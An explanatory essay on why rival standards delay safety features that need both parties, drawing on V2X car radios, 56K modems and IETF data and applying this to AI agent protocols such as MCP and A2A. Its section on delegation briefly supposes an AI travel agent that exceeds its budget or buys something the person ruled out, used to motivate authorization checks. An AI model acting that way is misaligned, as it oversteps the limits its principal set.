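# How standards wars delay safety features, and what this means for AI agent protocols

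## Standards, rival camps and safety features that need both sides

Some safety features work only when machines from different makers can exchange information. Two cars approaching a blind intersection, for example, could each broadcast their speed, heading and braking by radio, and each could warn its driver about the other. If the manufacturers chose different types of radio, neither car could read the other's broadcast, so neither driver would be warned. Two types of radio exist for this purpose. According to *Practical Considerations for Deployers of V2X* (2021), a guide for agencies that install them, they share a radio band and a set of message applications but do not work with each other.

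The same problem can arise between AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for example by calling software or buying goods. Suppose a restaurant's agent orders $4,000 of fish from a wholesaler's agent. The wholesaler would like proof that somebody at the restaurant authorized the agent to spend that much. The restaurant's agent may well carry such proof, but if the wholesaler's software cannot read the format, the wholesaler has to either refuse a legitimate order or fill it without checking the authorization.

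Car-to-car warnings and proof of spending authority are both coordination features, which work only if both parties support them in compatible forms. When firms disagree about which form to use, the feature can arrive years late or never. Vehicle radios, payment cards and internet security provide case studies, and in 2026 the firms that build AI agents are making similar choices.

### Features that work alone and features that do not

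A seat belt, by contrast, is a stand-alone feature because it protects its wearer whether or not anyone else on the road wears one. In the front seat of a passenger car, it cuts the risk of fatal injury by 45%, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). IIHS's *Seat belts*, from a US road safety institute that insurers fund, cites research in which an unbelted occupant raised the risk of injury or death to others in the same vehicle by 40%, but a belt still needs nobody else's cooperation to hold its wearer in place. Cameras and radar that detect obstacles from inside one car are also stand-alone features.

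Radios in cars can detect vehicles that cameras and radar cannot. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), a proposal to require radios in all new cars and other light vehicles, gave their range as 300 metres or more, including around corners and past other vehicles. The agency estimated that two warning applications alone would prevent hundreds of thousands of crashes and more than a thousand deaths a year. According to the proposal, the safety gain depends directly on the fraction of vehicles that have the equipment, so the first buyer of a radio gets no benefit until other cars have one too.

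Seat belts in half of all cars protect the people in those cars, but a radio helps only when both cars in an encounter have one. If half of all cars carry a radio and cars meet at random, that happens in a quarter of encounters (½ × ½). If the same radios are split equally between two incompatible types, each type is in a quarter of cars. Matching radios then meet in 1/16 of encounters for each type, or one in eight altogether. Drivers have paid for the same number of radios but get half the protection. Low uptake also limits protection without a split. If 10% of cars carry radios of a single type, the radios cover 1% of encounters.

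Economists call this pattern a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, gave the example of the telephone, whose usefulness depends on how many other households and businesses have joined the network. NHTSA applied the idea to cars. Drivers who buy a radio make other equipped drivers safer but aren't paid for it, and those who doubt that others will buy one have good reason not to buy one themselves. Both effects keep sales below the level that would be best for everyone.

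### What a standard is, and why firms fight over one

A compatibility standard is a set of design rules that lets independently made products work together. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, a survey of the economics, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) give the examples of thread sizes for nuts and bolts and the communication rules that all internet devices share. Compatibility standards are not binding by themselves, unlike legal standards such as the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which manufacturers must meet.

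Shapiro and Varian's *The Art of Standards Wars* describes standards wars as "battles for market dominance between incompatible technologies". Each technology has its own camp, meaning the firms and bodies that back it. In the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD to succeed the DVD, for example, each side set up its own industry forum to promote its format.

Technologies that look like rivals at first can turn out to serve different needs and avoid a standards war. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Bluetooth, which engineers first conceived as a way to network the home. Wi-Fi took that market, and Bluetooth went on to connect headsets and keyboards, where the two barely compete. Similarly, a new AI agent protocol can look like a challenger to an existing one when it does a different job.

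Firms can all want a common standard, because each would gain from compatibility, and still disagree about which one to adopt. A firm may hold patents on one design, be a year ahead in building it, or have an installed base to protect, meaning equipment or software that already uses a standard. Replacing an installed base costs money, so its owner tends to favour whatever standard keeps it useful. The disagreement is especially hard to settle for cars, because people keep them for many years and a wrong choice stays in use for as long.

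### Three routes to a common standard

The first route is victory in the market. Camps attract early buyers with low prices and promotions, and try to convince everyone else that they will win, because that expectation can be self-fulfilling. Once one standard pulls ahead, network effects tend to widen its lead. A few large players can also decide the outcome, and film studios played a large part in Blu-ray's victory. But there may be no clear winner. Makers of 56K modems, which once connected homes to the internet over telephone lines, ended their war with a compromise that combined elements of both designs. Two rival mobile phone technologies, CDMA and TDMA, each kept a large share of the world market.

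The second route is committee agreement, in which firms send engineers to a standards body that publishes a specification once a substantial majority supports it. Most accredited bodies require more than a simple majority, along with a formal response to every good-faith objection. Farrell and Simcoe note that these bodies typically have no power to enforce their standards. Their approval mainly signals that members intend to adopt the standard.

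The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, can define what it means to follow one of its standards but cannot make anyone follow it. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) says that publishing a standard involves no attempt to mandate its use or police it. The IETF's description of itself adds that "in no way does the IETF control, or even patrol, the Internet". Mark Nottingham, an IETF participant, wrote in 2024 that people there regularly have to remind others that "there are no standards police", and that power becomes visible when people adopt a standard.

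An industry consortium is a group of firms that manages one technology or platform. It can set conditions for its members, such as a promise to license relevant patents free of charge, but it cannot bind firms that don't join. Some consortia admit anyone, while others charge high fees and pick their members. Restricting membership makes agreement easier but leaves more firms that the consortium's conditions don't bind.

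The third route is a legal mandate. A regulator can compel firms to adopt a standard, but only within its legal powers. US law gives NHTSA broad authority over the safety of vehicles and their equipment, as the law firm Wiley noted in *DOT Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications*, but no control over the radio spectrum, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) manages. NHTSA withdrew its radio proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), citing the arrival of a second radio and the FCC's new rules for the band. By then, the FCC had reserved the vehicle safety part of the band for one of the two technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *Smart Cars and Trucks* (2021) called this in effect the selection of a national standard, and a departure from the FCC's usual practice of not designating a specific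 technology.

Private firms can sometimes impose a standard in a similar way. Walmart helped settle the design of radio tags for tracking goods by committing to one specification, and suppliers that wanted its business had reason to adopt it. Some standards wars also begin in the market but are resolved by a standards body or a dominant firm.

Firms can also keep their preferred designs and build a gateway, a system that translates between two standards. According to Farrell and Simcoe, the drawbacks are the expense of translation and perhaps some loss of quality. How much a loss matters depends on the content. A wrong font in a translated document is a nuisance, but it could be expensive if translation removed the upper limit on an agent's spending authority.

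### How AI agents work together

An agent protocol is a shared set of message formats and rules that agents use to reach tools, services or other agents. Two have spread widely. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026), written for the foundation that hosts A2A, explains the two using the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient.

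The supplier first publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable description of its agent, at a predictable web address. The card lists what the agent can do, which protocol versions it supports and what security it requires. The restaurant's agent reads the card, decides that the supplier is suitable and sends a request. Because sourcing the ingredient takes time, the supplier's agent turns the request into a task with its own identifier. It can report progress on the task, suggest a substitute if the ingredient is out of stock, or pause until the restaurant supplies more information or authorization. It then returns a result, such as a quote with a price and delivery time. The restaurant's agent never needs to see how the supplier's agent did the work. Meanwhile, it uses MCP to check the restaurant's own inventory.

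A2A also lets an agent declare extensions, which are extra rules for a particular field such as payments. If an Agent Card marks an extension as required, the interaction goes ahead only if both sides support it. Such an extension can carry proof that a customer authorized a payment. A supplier that requires the proof is safer, but it turns away every customer whose agent does not support the extension, so it has a commercial reason to wait until most agents do.

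### The safety features at stake

The most basic of these features is identity, a reliable way to tell which agent is making a request. Many people currently avoid the problem by sharing their own passwords with their agents. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. A shop that receives a customer's password may be unable to tell the agent from the customer, and its records will attribute the agent's actions to the customer.

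What an agent may do depends on delegation, which means passing limited authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026), a digital identity specialist, gives the example of a software travel agent that is asked to book a trip within certain limits and goes over budget or buys something the person had ruled out. Knowing which software made the booking reveals very little about whether it had permission. A service can sometimes confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it, which is better for the person's privacy. Checking permission gets harder when the agent creates a second agent to do part of the job, because the airline or hotel may then need to know whether the original limits still apply.

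The remaining kind of feature is the safety signal, a machine-readable instruction for another system to stop, withdraw trust, keep a record or respect a limit. Suppose a company discovers that someone has hijacked its purchasing agent. It can shut down the copy on its own servers, but to stop suppliers from honouring orders that the hijacker sends from elsewhere, it must send each of them a message that their software recognises and acts on.

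Agents have stand-alone protections as well. A company can, without anyone else's agreement, run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what the agent can access. It can also make the agent ask a person before each important step, though NIST warns that people who face too many requests start to approve them without reading. These measures limit what a company's own agent can do, but they give the company little help in judging an unfamiliar agent from outside. That requires identity, delegation and safety signals in a form that both sides share.

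The firms and standards bodies involved have not agreed on that form. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) reports that communication between agents has largely converged on A2A and access to tools on MCP, while identity and delegation have many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards runs two identity companies and so has a commercial interest in the field looking open. A long list of projects also does not prove that there is a standards war. In October 2026, Flanagan compared the AI work of two major internet standards bodies in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* and found less direct duplication than one might expect, with many of the groups that had "AI" in their names working on different problems.

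### How much of the delay comes from rivalry?

A rivalry between standards is responsible only for the delay beyond what a safety feature would have faced under a single standard. Even under a single standard, the delay can be long for features that work only when both sides have them. In its 2017 proposal, NHTSA predicted that without a mandate a critical mass of equipped cars "would take many years to develop, if ever". It reasoned that early buyers would gain little, that drivers replace their cars slowly, and that changing economic conditions and unclear signals from buyers could undermine manufacturers' plans. The agency made this prediction before there was much rivalry between standards. It had built its technical case around one radio, and it later said that the rival emerged only after the proposal.

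Farrell and Simcoe raise the possibility that firms end up in standards wars because they already have conflicts they cannot resolve. If so, a war may be partly a result of whatever is delaying the feature, and forcing everyone onto one standard would recover only some of the lost time. Separating the effect of the war from that of the underlying conflict requires cases in which similar features spread with and without a rival standard. It also requires a clear account of what rivalry adds to the usual delay in getting many independent firms to act together.

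## How rivalry between standards turns into delay

A feature that works only when both sides have it spreads slowly even when everyone agrees on the design, because the earliest adopters find few partners. A rival standard adds to the delay because some adopters can't use the feature with each other, buyers have a reason to wait for a winner, and each standard's backers have a reason to hold out for their own design. Simple models give a rough idea of how large each effect can be and what it depends on.

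### Fewer matching pairs

As with the car radios, if a share p of all parties has equipment for the feature, two parties that meet at random both have it with probability p². If the equipped parties are split equally among n incompatible standards, two equipped parties use the same standard with probability 1/n, so the chance that the feature works falls to p²/n. If 40% of parties have the equipment, the feature works in 16% of encounters with a single standard and 8% with two rival standards.

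| Share of parties equipped | Encounters covered, one standard | Two equal camps | Three equal camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 36% | 18% | 12% |
| 80% | 64% | 32% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 33.3% |

The lost coverage also means delay. For two equal camps to reach the 16% coverage that one standard gave, the equipped share has to rise from 40% to about 57%. If another 5% of parties buy the equipment each year, that takes more than three years. In general, n equal camps need √n times as many equipped parties to match a single standard, which is 41% more for two camps and 73% more for three. Two equal camps can never match a single standard that covers more than half of encounters, because they cover only half even when everyone has bought the equipment.

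A split into unequal camps reduces coverage less than an even split does. If one camp has 80% of the equipped parties and the other has 20%, two equipped parties match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and coverage at p = 0.4 is about 11%. The loss also shrinks if parties mostly deal with others in their own camp, or if some of them support both standards.

### Buyers who wait

A buyer who picks a standard before the contest is over will have to pay again if that standard loses. If the equipment costs k, the buyer will need it sooner or later, and the chosen standard wins with probability q, then buying early costs an expected (1−q)k more than waiting for the winner and paying k once. Buying early makes sense only if the private benefit of using the feature during the contest is greater than (1−q)k.

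Suppose a car radio costs $300, two standards are equally likely to win, and the contest will last three years. Buying now carries an expected extra cost of $150, because there is a one-in-two chance that the buyer will have to replace the radio. The radio would be worth $120 a year to its owner if it worked with every other car, but only a quarter of other cars carry the matching type, so it is worth $30 a year, or $90 over the three years. That is less than the $150, so the buyer waits.

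But the radio would also have protected the drivers of other cars. If that protection is worth another $90, the total benefit is $180, which exceeds the expected cost of $150. The buyer counts only their own $90, so they would still wait even if the benefit to other drivers were ten times as large.

With a single standard, q is 1 and the extra cost is zero, so someone who will need a radio anyway may as well buy it now. The calculation therefore measures only the waiting that rivalry causes, not waiting that would also happen under a single standard, such as waiting because prices are falling or because the buyer may never need the equipment. It also assumes that changing standards costs as much as the original purchase. If a software update is enough, a wrong choice costs much less.

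One buyer's decision to wait can lead others to wait, because each buyer who holds back leaves the next one with fewer compatible partners. There is some evidence that buyers behave this way. Dranove and Gandal, cited in Farrell and Simcoe's survey, found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival to the DVD, temporarily slowed sales of DVD players before DIVX reached the shops.

Buyers also hesitate when choosing between an old standard and a new one. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, modelled an industry that can only move to a new standard gradually. The first users to switch lose compatibility with everyone who has not yet switched, so they bear a disproportionate share of the burden of the transition. The industry may then stay with the old standard even when a change would leave its users better off overall, which the paper calls excess inertia. In a 1985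 article, Farrell and Saloner had shown that uncertainty alone can have this effect. Firms that would all gain from switching may each wait for another to start, because none of them knows how keen the others are.

In the 1986 model, an industry can also make the opposite error and change standards too readily, which the article calls excess momentum. This can happen because newcomers who choose the new standard have no reason to consider the losses to users of the old one. So an installed base does not always slow a new feature down.

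### Camps that hold out

Buyers would have less reason to wait if the camps settled quickly. Each camp may well prefer either common standard to none, but it earns more if that standard is its own. If neither camp can buy the other out or find a compromise, the contest becomes a war of attrition, in which each side endures the delay in the hope that the other gives in first. Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004) trace the first models of this kind to evolutionary biology, where researchers used them to study conflict.

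The simplest version has two identical camps. A camp receives *a* if it wins and a smaller amount *b* if it concedes, and it loses *c* for each year without agreement. Neither camp can be sure when the other will concede. A camp would wait if it knew its rival would concede next month, and it would concede today if it knew its rival never would. If both camps follow the same strategy, each must therefore be indifferent between conceding now and holding out a little longer.

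That condition determines how long the contest lasts. Let λ be the rate at which a camp concedes, so that the chance of its conceding during a short time dt is λ·dt. Holding out for that long costs the other camp c·dt. With probability λ·dt the wait pays off, and the camp gets a instead of b. Setting the cost equal to the expected gain gives

c = λ(a − b), so λ = c/(a − b).

Since either camp can end the contest, it ends at twice that rate, and the expected delay is

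1/(2λ) = (a − b)/(2c).

Suppose that winning is worth $300 million to a camp and conceding is worth $100 million, because the loser has to redesign its products and pay for licences. Each year of delay costs each camp $50 million in lost sales. Each camp then concedes at a rate of 0.25 a year, and the expected delay is two years, though about one contest in twelve lasts more than five.

The delay also hurts the camps. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected prize is $200 million, the average of the two prizes. But over two years it spends an expected $100 million on waiting. That leaves $100 million, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. If the camps had tossed a coin at the start, each could have expected $200 million, and the public would have had a standard two years earlier.

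Losses to people outside the camps also don't affect how long the contest lasts. Suppose the missing safety feature costs the public $500 million a year in injuries and damage. The expected delay is still two years, so the public can expect to lose $1 billion while the camps compete over a difference of $200 million. If the camps had to pay for that harm in equal parts, a year of delay would cost each of them $300 million instead of $50 million, and the expected delay would fall to four months. Later sections cover rules that raise the cost of waiting or shrink the prize for winning.

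Safety features are therefore especially prone to long standoffs. Firms lose sales when they delay a popular consumer product, which gives them a reason to settle, but they may lose very little by delaying a feature that mainly protects strangers. A camp that still earns good money from an older product loses even less. If a year of delay cost each camp only $10 million, the expected delay in the example would be ten years.

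These figures rest on strong assumptions: the two camps are evenly matched and know each other's payoffs, nothing changes while they wait, and no deadline or outside authority cuts the contest short. Contests between unequal camps may end much sooner, so the longest delays are likely when neither side is stronger. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) point out in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* that there is often another equilibrium, in which one side concedes immediately because everyone expects the other to prevail. They suggest that IBM may once have been the expected winner in computing, and AT&T in US telecommunications.

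Farrell and Simcoe give several reasons why firms don't just pay each other to settle. Consumers seldom take part in standards negotiations, so payments between competitors in return for agreement could raise antitrust problems. Payments could also encourage firms to submit weak proposals just to be bought off. Trading a concession now for one in a later negotiation requires trusting the other side to keep its word. Technical compromise is more common, and many standards include options that let vendors differ, but eventually the participants may have to choose one design.

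### Committees and markets

Firms usually seek such an agreement in a standards committee. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared negotiation in a committee with a market in which firms make irrevocable choices without talking to each other. The market produces a common standard if one firm moves first and the others follow, but firms can also commit to different standards. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to end in a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed.

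Farrell and Saloner then looked at a mixture of the two, in which firms negotiate but can also act alone. In their model, the option to act alone improves the negotiations, because a firm that commits itself publicly can break a deadlock by giving the others a reason to follow. So a product launch during committee talks does not necessarily mean the talks have failed.

Standards committees can be slow. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991, according to Farrell and Simcoe. That includes drafting, testing and formal review, which take time even when nobody disagrees. Measuring how much time disagreement adds requires a comparison with similar work in which the participants had little to fight over.

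### Eight extra months at the IETF

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, a draft of his 2012 article, found such a comparison at the IETF, the internet standards body. His data cover 2,601 proposals considered by 249 IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. In those years the IETF changed from a largely academic community into one where companies had a lot of money at stake. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Microsoft and AOL, for example, each brought proposals to an instant messaging working group while they were fighting over the same issue in the market.

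Simcoe measured commercial stakes with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on each working group's email list that ended in .com or .net over the year before a proposal arrived. A high share suggested that the group's technology was close to the market, where a decision could help one company's product and hurt another's.

Commercial groups might be slower for other reasons, such as working on harder problems. To check for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards, including experimental ideas and advice on how to run a network. These documents go through the same process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to block them because nobody has to comply with them. If commercial groups were slow only because their work was hard, both kinds of document should have slowed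 down.

As the commercial share of a group rose from 60% to 100%, standards took steadily longer, while the other documents took about the same time. In the main estimate, each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard. The average standard took 774 days, or a little over two years, from first submission to final revision.

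The size of the effect depends on the method. Comparing documents within the same working group gives a delay of 5.4 days per point, while correcting for the possibility that authors moved controversial proposals off the standards track gives 12.3 days. A 30-point rise would therefore add about five months to a year. The role of patents is less certain. Standards took somewhat longer in groups whose participants held many relevant patents, but the difference largely disappeared in the comparison with other documents.

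Two further results fit the idea that the delay comes from bargaining. The gap between standards and other documents was about five months longer when an author came from a university or non-profit organization. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade because they usually worked on only one or two standards and could not offer a company a concession on another. The effect of commercial participation was also strongest where companies were launching new products, in applications (the layer agent protocols belong to) and the transport protocols beneath them. It was weaker for the older technology that moves data across the network.

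The study is good evidence that conflicting commercial interests slow committees down, but it covers only part of the delay in a standards war. It measures the time to publication, so it leaves out any further years in which buyers wait or own incompatible equipment. The IETF also had few competitors in setting internet infrastructure standards, so the arguments mostly stayed inside one organization. And a group can include many companies without having two rival designs to choose between. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of how long commercial conflict delayed agreement on a typical internet standard in that period, but there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for cars or payment cards.

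### The 56K modem war

With modems, the dispute reached the market. Companies introduced 56K modems in two incompatible designs, and a home user got the full speed only if the internet provider's equipment used the same design. Providers therefore had a large influence on which standard would win. If they had mainly wanted to be compatible with each other, providers in the same area would have tended to choose the same design.

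Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2004) found in *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* that providers were less likely to adopt a modem design if more of their competitors had adopted it. This surprised the researchers, because people in the industry had expected the market to settle on one design or the other. A likely explanation is that a provider could stand out by serving customers whose modems did not work at full speed with its rivals.

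If that is right, a split can last even when no camp is deliberately holding out, because each provider is making a sensible choice for its own business. Augereau and colleagues suggest that this may have kept the market from settling on a standard until an outside organization intervened. The companies eventually adopted a compromise negotiated at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Farrell and Simcoe's survey cites the same research as evidence that the contest delayed consumer purchases.

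*Coordination costs and standard setting*, a later analysis of the 56K modem case, argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here, and pays more attention to how market events and the negotiations influenced each other. The war-of-attrition formula assumes a simple test of endurance between two camps, but in this case the providers had interests of their own, and the companies were selling modems while they negotiated.

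### When rivalry speeds things up

Some economists think standards wars move quickly. Each camp wants to sign up early users before the other does, so it has a strong incentive to launch quickly and cut prices. The buyer of the $300 radio, for example, needed a discount of just over $60 to have a reason to buy now. A company that expected early sales to decide the contest might offer that discount and recover the money after winning. If there were only one standard and no company owned it, perhaps nobody would pay for the discount. Rivalry could then speed up a feature that had stalled because its first users got so little out of it.

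But sales are a poor measure of progress for a feature that both parties to an encounter must have. While two equal camps compete, they must together equip at least 41% more parties than a single standard would have, or the feature will work in fewer encounters. A price war could achieve that, particularly if the alternative was almost no sales at all. It is less plausible if the single standard would have spread reasonably well on its own. The outlook is better if one camp pulls ahead early, because fewer buyers end up with the wrong equipment and buyers who were waiting can go ahead.

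Delay can also lead to a better design. In Farrell and Simcoe's 2009 model, each camp knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. A camp with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better proposal wins. Choosing at random would be quicker but would pick the worse proposal half the time.

How long the public waits for the better design depends on how good the two proposals are. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the winner earns 50% more than the loser from whichever design they adopt, and both discount the future at 10% a year. A proposal of quality 0.5 then gives way to one of 0.6 after about 1.4 years, while a proposal of 0.9 gives way to one of 0.95 after about 8.3 years. In the second contest everybody waits nearly six times as long for an improvement of about 6%, and even the winner might have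 preferred a quick random choice. The delay is proportional to the winner's advantage over the loser, so if that advantage is small, the camps settle on the better design quickly.

A camp may also hold out because it is rich, although in the model it does so only because its proposal is good. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often more eager than large ones to have any standard, so a war of attrition may favour the large firms' proposals whatever their quality.

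In Simcoe's model of committees, too, some delay is worthwhile, because the technology can improve while the members argue. Members wait too long only if they disagree about who should win and also find it costly to compensate the losers. In earlier drafts, Simcoe found that standards with longer delays received more citations. This might mean that they were better, or that important standards attract both more citations and more arguments.

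Farrell and Simcoe find that shrinking the prize for winning need not weaken companies' incentive to develop good designs, and can even strengthen it. They also find that a war of attrition gives companies fairly weak incentives to improve their proposals. Even these incentives can be too strong, because a company that improves its design, but not by enough to win, holds out longer before conceding, and everyone gets the same standard later.

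## Vehicle-to-vehicle warnings: two incompatible radios

US regulators reserved radio spectrum for vehicle safety in 1999, yet very few American cars can send or receive a warning in 2026. Competition between two incompatible radios explains only part of this delay. The second radio arrived about 17 years after regulators reserved the spectrum, so rivalry can't explain the delay before then, and afterwards it was one of several causes.

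### What a car broadcasts

Both radios carry much the same "basic safety message", whose contents NHTSA set out in its 2017 proposal. Ten times a second, a car broadcasts its position, speed and heading, whether it is braking, and the exact time of the measurements.

Each message also has a number from 0 to 127, which lets a receiver put messages in order and notice gaps. A random temporary ID lets the receiver tell whether ten messages came from one car or two. Messages don't include the owner's name or the vehicle identification number.

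Because old data is dangerous when cars are moving, NHTSA proposed limiting its age to 150 milliseconds, in which time a car at 54 km/h travels just over two metres. Each car shifts its broadcasts by a random few milliseconds so that nearby cars don't all transmit at once. At a very busy interchange, about 800 cars could be in range of one receiver.

The receiving car predicts the collision. Suppose two cars are approaching an intersection at right angles. One is 60 metres from the crossing point, travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), and the other is 80 metres from it, travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). If neither changes speed, both will reach it in four seconds. A building may hide each car from the other's driver and cameras, but the cars are 100 metres apart, well within radio range.

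If the first driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 45 metres to stop. It has 60 metres, so the warning has to come within a second. Real warning software also has to allow for turns and position errors, and it can repeat the calculation whenever a new message arrives.

A false message could make a driver brake for a car that isn't there, so the sender signs every message. Each car holds a secret key and a certificate from a trusted authority. The car uses the secret key to compute a digital signature, which the receiver checks with the public key in the car's certificate. The check fails if anyone has altered the message or if the sender isn't enrolled in the system.

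A message with a valid signature can still be wrong, because an enrolled car can have a faulty GPS receiver. NHTSA therefore proposed that cars report suspicious senders to a central security system, which would notify other cars which senders to ignore. To make tracking harder, each car changes its certificate and its temporary ID together every five minutes. If it changed only one, an eavesdropper could use the other to link the car's old and new identities.

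### Why neither radio hears the other

Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) is a variant of Wi-Fi. Its rival, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), comes from mobile phone technology, but cars can use it to reach each other without a phone mast. The engineering body IEEE published the standard for DSRC's radio in 2010, and the mobile industry completed the first C-V2X standard in 2016.

DSRC and C-V2X radios can send the same speed and position data, but they turn it into radio signals differently. They also share the channel differently, since a DSRC radio waits until the channel is quiet before transmitting, while C-V2X radios transmit in timed slots. Each type of radio receives the other's broadcasts as interference, so agreeing on the message is not enough for cars to communicate. NHTSA's proposal would have allowed other radios only if they could also communicate with DSRC.

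Each camp said its own radio performed better. *An assessment of LTE-V2X (PC5) and 802.11p direct communications technologies* (2017), from 5GAA, an industry association that promotes C-V2X, simulated both radios. At urban junctions, 96% of warnings between vehicles got through with C-V2X and 78% with DSRC. In *FCC Actions, Incompatible Options Muddy V2X Outlook*, an article from about 2020 in the trade magazine Mobility Engineering, a manager at the chipmaker NXP said C-V2X was worse on some key measures and would take many more years to mature.

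A roadside gateway could in principle translate between the two radios, as ground stations do for two types of aircraft radio. The NXP manager thought translation would probably take too long for urgent warnings. A car with both radios avoids the translation, but the second radio adds cost.

### From reserved spectrum to a proposed mandate

The FCC reserved 75 MHz of spectrum around 5.9 GHz for vehicle communications in 1999, but this gave nobody a reason to buy a radio. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2021 that public bodies and companies had spent more than $2.2 billion since 2003 on testing and deploying dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). The full set of DSRC standards, including the procedures for certifying equipment, was not ready until 2016.

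By 2014, the US Department of Transportation (DOT), NHTSA's parent department, thought the technology was ready. Carmakers that responded to NHTSA's consultation that year generally supported the technology but wanted the federal government to require radios in new cars, protect the spectrum and set up the security system.

NHTSA published its proposal in January 2017. If the rule had become final in 2019, carmakers would have started installing radios in 2021, and every new car and light truck would have had one by 2023. NHTSA put the cost at $135 to $300 per vehicle. It based its benefit estimates on two warnings, one for cars crossing at intersections and one for drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. It expected them to prevent about 425,000 to 595,000 crashes and save 955 to 1,321 lives a year once the whole fleet had them.

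Those benefits would have taken decades to arrive in full. NHTSA expected total benefits to exceed total costs in 2029 at the earliest. By 2051, it expected savings of $53 billion to $71 billion a year, against annual costs of $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion. The proposal did not require carmakers to provide any warnings. NHTSA expected them to add the warning software voluntarily because it would cost very little once the radios were in place.

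### Toyota's reversal and the end of DSRC

The proposal stalled when a new administration took office later that month, according to a December 2019 investigation by Consumer Reports, a US consumer organization. General Motors put DSRC in its Cadillac CTS sedan in 2017 but never added it to a second model. In April 2018, Toyota announced it would start installing DSRC across its US range in 2021.

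Toyota dropped the plan a year later. Two of the FCC's five commissioners had warned the company to hold off while the FCC reconsidered the use of the band. Hilary Cain, a Toyota policy manager, told Consumer Reports that the FCC's proceeding had "put a chill on the entire industry". Ford, meanwhile, planned to put C-V2X in new models by 2022, partly because its cars already had cellular modems.

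The pressure on the spectrum came largely from Wi-Fi. In 2012, Congress told the FCC to examine whether Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices could share the band. In November 2020, the FCC gave them the lower 45 MHz and kept the upper 30 MHz for vehicles, but only those using C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) lists three of the reasons: DSRC had not come into wide use in 20 years, other technologies could provide the safety features or already did, and the extra spectrum would allow faster Wi-Fi. DOT objected that 30 MHz was too little and that DSRC could save lives immediately.

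Two transport associations went to court to recover the lower 45 MHz and lost in 2022. The FCC's old technical rules still required DSRC in the part of the band it had assigned to C-V2X, so anyone using C-V2X there needed a waiver. The FCC granted the first waivers in April 2023.

NHTSA withdrew its proposal that November because of the new radio and the changed spectrum rules. It said in its Federal Register notice (2023) that most organizations that commented supported a mandate, but that it would need significant analysis before deciding whether to have a standard at all.

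The FCC finally adopted technical rules for C-V2X in November 2024. Operators of roadside equipment must stop using DSRC by 14 December 2026, according to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025).

There appears to be no reliable count of cars with either radio in 2026. The Congressional Research Service put the number of vehicles equipped with DSRC between 2017 and early 2021 at about 15,000, or roughly one in 16,000 US cars and light trucks. If they were spread evenly across the country, about one encounter in 260 million would be between two of them. In February 2025, the FCC had 124 active licensees and called DSRC deployment "extremely sparse", but its licences cover roadside equipment and don't show how many cars have radios. The number of US cars with C-V2X is just as unclear, since Ford's plan shows only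 what the company intended in 2019.

### What did waiting cost?

Both camps argued their case with estimates of lives saved. The University of Michigan's *Connected vehicle tech* summarizes a 2018 study of what would happen if the government waited for C-V2X instead of requiring DSRC. The university was running a large DSRC trial in Ann Arbor at the time. In *DSRC vs. Waiting for C-V2V* (2017), the transport consultant McGurrin asked the same question and proposed using both radios for a while. 5GAA compared how many lives each radio would save in the European Union.

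| Study | Mandate assumed | Take-up assumed | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Starts in 2019, or three to seven years later | All new vehicles, whichever radio | A three-year delay costs 7.4–8.1 million crashes and 40,717–44,558 deaths |
| McGurrin | NHTSA's phase-in | Radios in all new vehicles by year 3, warnings by year 8 | A three-year delay costs 2,200–3,100 lives, and a five-year delay 3,800–5,200 |
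| 5GAA | None | Market forecasts (low), or all new vehicles by 2025 (high) | By 2040, C-V2X saves 29,000–59,000 lives in the EU and DSRC saves 20,000–39,000 |

The Michigan researchers and McGurrin both measured the harm from a late mandate. They assumed that the two radios would work equally well and that the government would eventually require one of them. Their figures therefore can't show how many deaths the rivalry led to in a country that never adopted a mandate.

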